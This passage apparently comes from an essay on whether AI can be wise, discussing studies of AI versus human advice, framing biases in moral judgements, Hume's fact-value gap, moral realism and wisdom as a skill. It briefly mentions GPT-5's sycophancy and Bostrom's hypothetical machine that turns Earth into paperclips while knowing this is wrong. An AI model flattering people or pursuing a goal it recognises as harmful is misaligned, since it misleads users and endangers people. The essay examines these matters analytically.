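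To test whether a model says "I don't know" when it should, the test's writer must already know which questions are unanswerable. Even a good test therefore can't show whether the model would notice a possibility that the writer missed.

### Advice from Reddit and from language models

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared AI advice with popular human advice. They took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, they collected the top-rated comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. People who give advice in their work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, scored each reply from 1 to 7 on six qualities, including warmth and likely effectiveness, without knowing who had written it. They then ranked the four replies. This study and a follow-up involved 210 raters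 in total.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ranked above the best human comments, and their lead grew when the raters considered long-term benefit. The raters often recognised the AI replies but still preferred them. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, the tendency to please people instead of being objective. A more capable model therefore doesn't always give better advice, at least in these raters' opinion. Both models are now well behind the best models.

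Nobody followed the advice, so its long-term benefit was a guess. Each adviser had to reply in a single message, whereas a wise one might have asked a question first. Kumar and colleagues left out distressing cases such as acute crises, where bad advice could do the most harm. They also acknowledge that some of the posts may have been in the models' training data.

Legal questions often have no single right answer. Sixteen American law professors wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask about contract law and compared anonymous answers from their colleagues and from language models. The professors preferred the models' answers about 75 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that models can explain a matter of judgement well to a student, but advising a client also involves finding out what the client wants and what the client has left unsaid.

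Rating answers one at a time can also miss inconsistency. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes tests in which models' moral judgements shifted depending on whether a question was framed towards "yes" or "no". A woman might ask whether she should leave her job and be told no, then ask whether she should stay and be told no again. Each answer might be well written and get a high rating. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people do. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a bias towards inaction could be a useful safeguard, but would want the system to recognise when it was inappropriate.

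Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that the moral reasoning of language models is "way better" than the average person's. This may be true of single written answers, but the average person is a low standard for wisdom. Johnson and colleagues think that tests can only be a start and that people will have to judge a machine's wisdom by what it does in the world, so they recommend introducing such machines slowly.

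### One kidney and two patients

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two suitable patients, aged 25 and 60. A superintelligence correctly predicts that the kidney would give the younger patient another 30 years of life and the older patient another 12. The older patient has waited four years longer. One rule gives the kidney to whoever will gain the most years, and another gives it to whoever has waited longest. The hospital knows everything relevant about what will happen, but still has to choose a rule.

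The machine could find out what patients, doctors and the public want. These are facts too, and knowing them would settle many practical disputes. For example, a patient choosing between two treatments may only need an accurate description of life after each. But if people want different things, someone has to decide how much each person's wishes count. A vote is one way to decide, but choosing to hold a vote is itself a judgement about what is fair.

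The general argument, usually traced to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, is that factual statements don't logically imply what anyone ought to do without at least one premise about what matters. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, who disagree with Ackoff and think machines can be wise, also separate facts from ethics. They define a wise agent as one that has a theory of the facts in its domain and a theory of ethics, and acts well by both in every situation it might meet. But the definition doesn't specify which ethical theory is correct. If any theory is allowed, a machine that consistently followed a cruel one could count as wise.

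The philosopher Cheng-hung Tsai, who thinks artificial wisdom is possible, discusses an argument that it is not. According to the argument, a wise agent must be able to question whether its final goal is worth pursuing, while a merely intelligent one can only look for ways to achieve it. A satnav has this limitation, since it plans a route without evaluating the reason for the journey, but language models do not obviously have it, because they can already discuss whether a goal is worthwhile. Such a discussion has to appeal to other values, however, and information about the world alone does not seem able to supply the values it starts from.

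### The moral realist's reply

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If realists are right, "it is wrong to torture people for fun" is a fact, and a machine that knew everything would know it. The machine would also know who should get the kidney, or that neither choice is better. Hume's argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that moral truths don't follow from other facts.

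It is less clear how a machine could discover moral truths. The two rules for allocating kidneys predict the same hospital records, so the records cannot show which rule is right, just as the film of the apple could not show whether Einstein or Newton was right. Realists can answer that people discovered that there are infinitely many prime numbers without doing an experiment. Mathematicians start from axioms and check each step of a proof. In ethics, people compare general principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise both until they fit, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

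A superintelligence could check moral judgements for consistency far more thoroughly than any person could. It could find contradictions nobody had noticed, and clear up the many moral disagreements that depend on factual mistakes about, for example, whether a punishment deters crime. But two careful reasoners who start from different judgements might each reach a consistent view, and consistency alone would not show which was true.

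Knowing what is right may also not be enough to make a machine do it. A doctor can know that smoking will probably shorten his life and still light a cigarette. For this reason, Frické counts acting on one's knowledge as part of wisdom. Johnson and colleagues recall the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips and kills everyone in the process. Such a machine might know that this was wrong. Some philosophers would deny this, because they think anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least slightly motivated to avoid it. Even if they are right, the machine could still predict what people would call wrong and do it anyway.

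### Wisdom as a skill

Aristotle observed that young people can be excellent at geometry but are seldom wise, because practical wisdom requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes time. Sardar describes a modern version of this view from the philosopher Jason Swartwood, who compares wisdom to the skill of an expert firefighter. If this is right, a machine could know every general truth about human life and still lack wisdom.

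Sardar accepts that AI would be well suited to the job if wisdom were only a skill of this kind. He thinks it also requires compassion, responsibility and knowledge that people acquire only by belonging to a community. He adds that people are the ultimate judges of who is wise, and concludes that wisdom is "essentially a human attribute". This doesn't follow, since people can also judge qualities that non-humans have. His point about responsibility is stronger. When a machine's advice turns out badly, somebody else has to answer for it, though this may have more to do with our institutions than with the quality of the advice.

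The skill view raises a practical problem, because people and machines learn much less from experience without clear feedback. A firefighter sees within minutes whether a decision worked, but the political experts Tetlock studied forecast badly despite years of experience. Feedback is even worse for the largest decisions in life. People who emigrate never find out how their lives would have gone if they had stayed, and the move may have changed what they want from life.

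A machine could learn from the accounts of millions of people who had faced a similar choice, which no human adviser can do. It could also practise on simulated people, if the simulations were good enough. But AlphaZero could learn from playing against itself only because the rules of chess determine who has won. To practise decisions about marriage or war in the same way, a machine would need a rule for scoring the results, and somebody would first have to decide what makes a marriage good or a war worth fighting.
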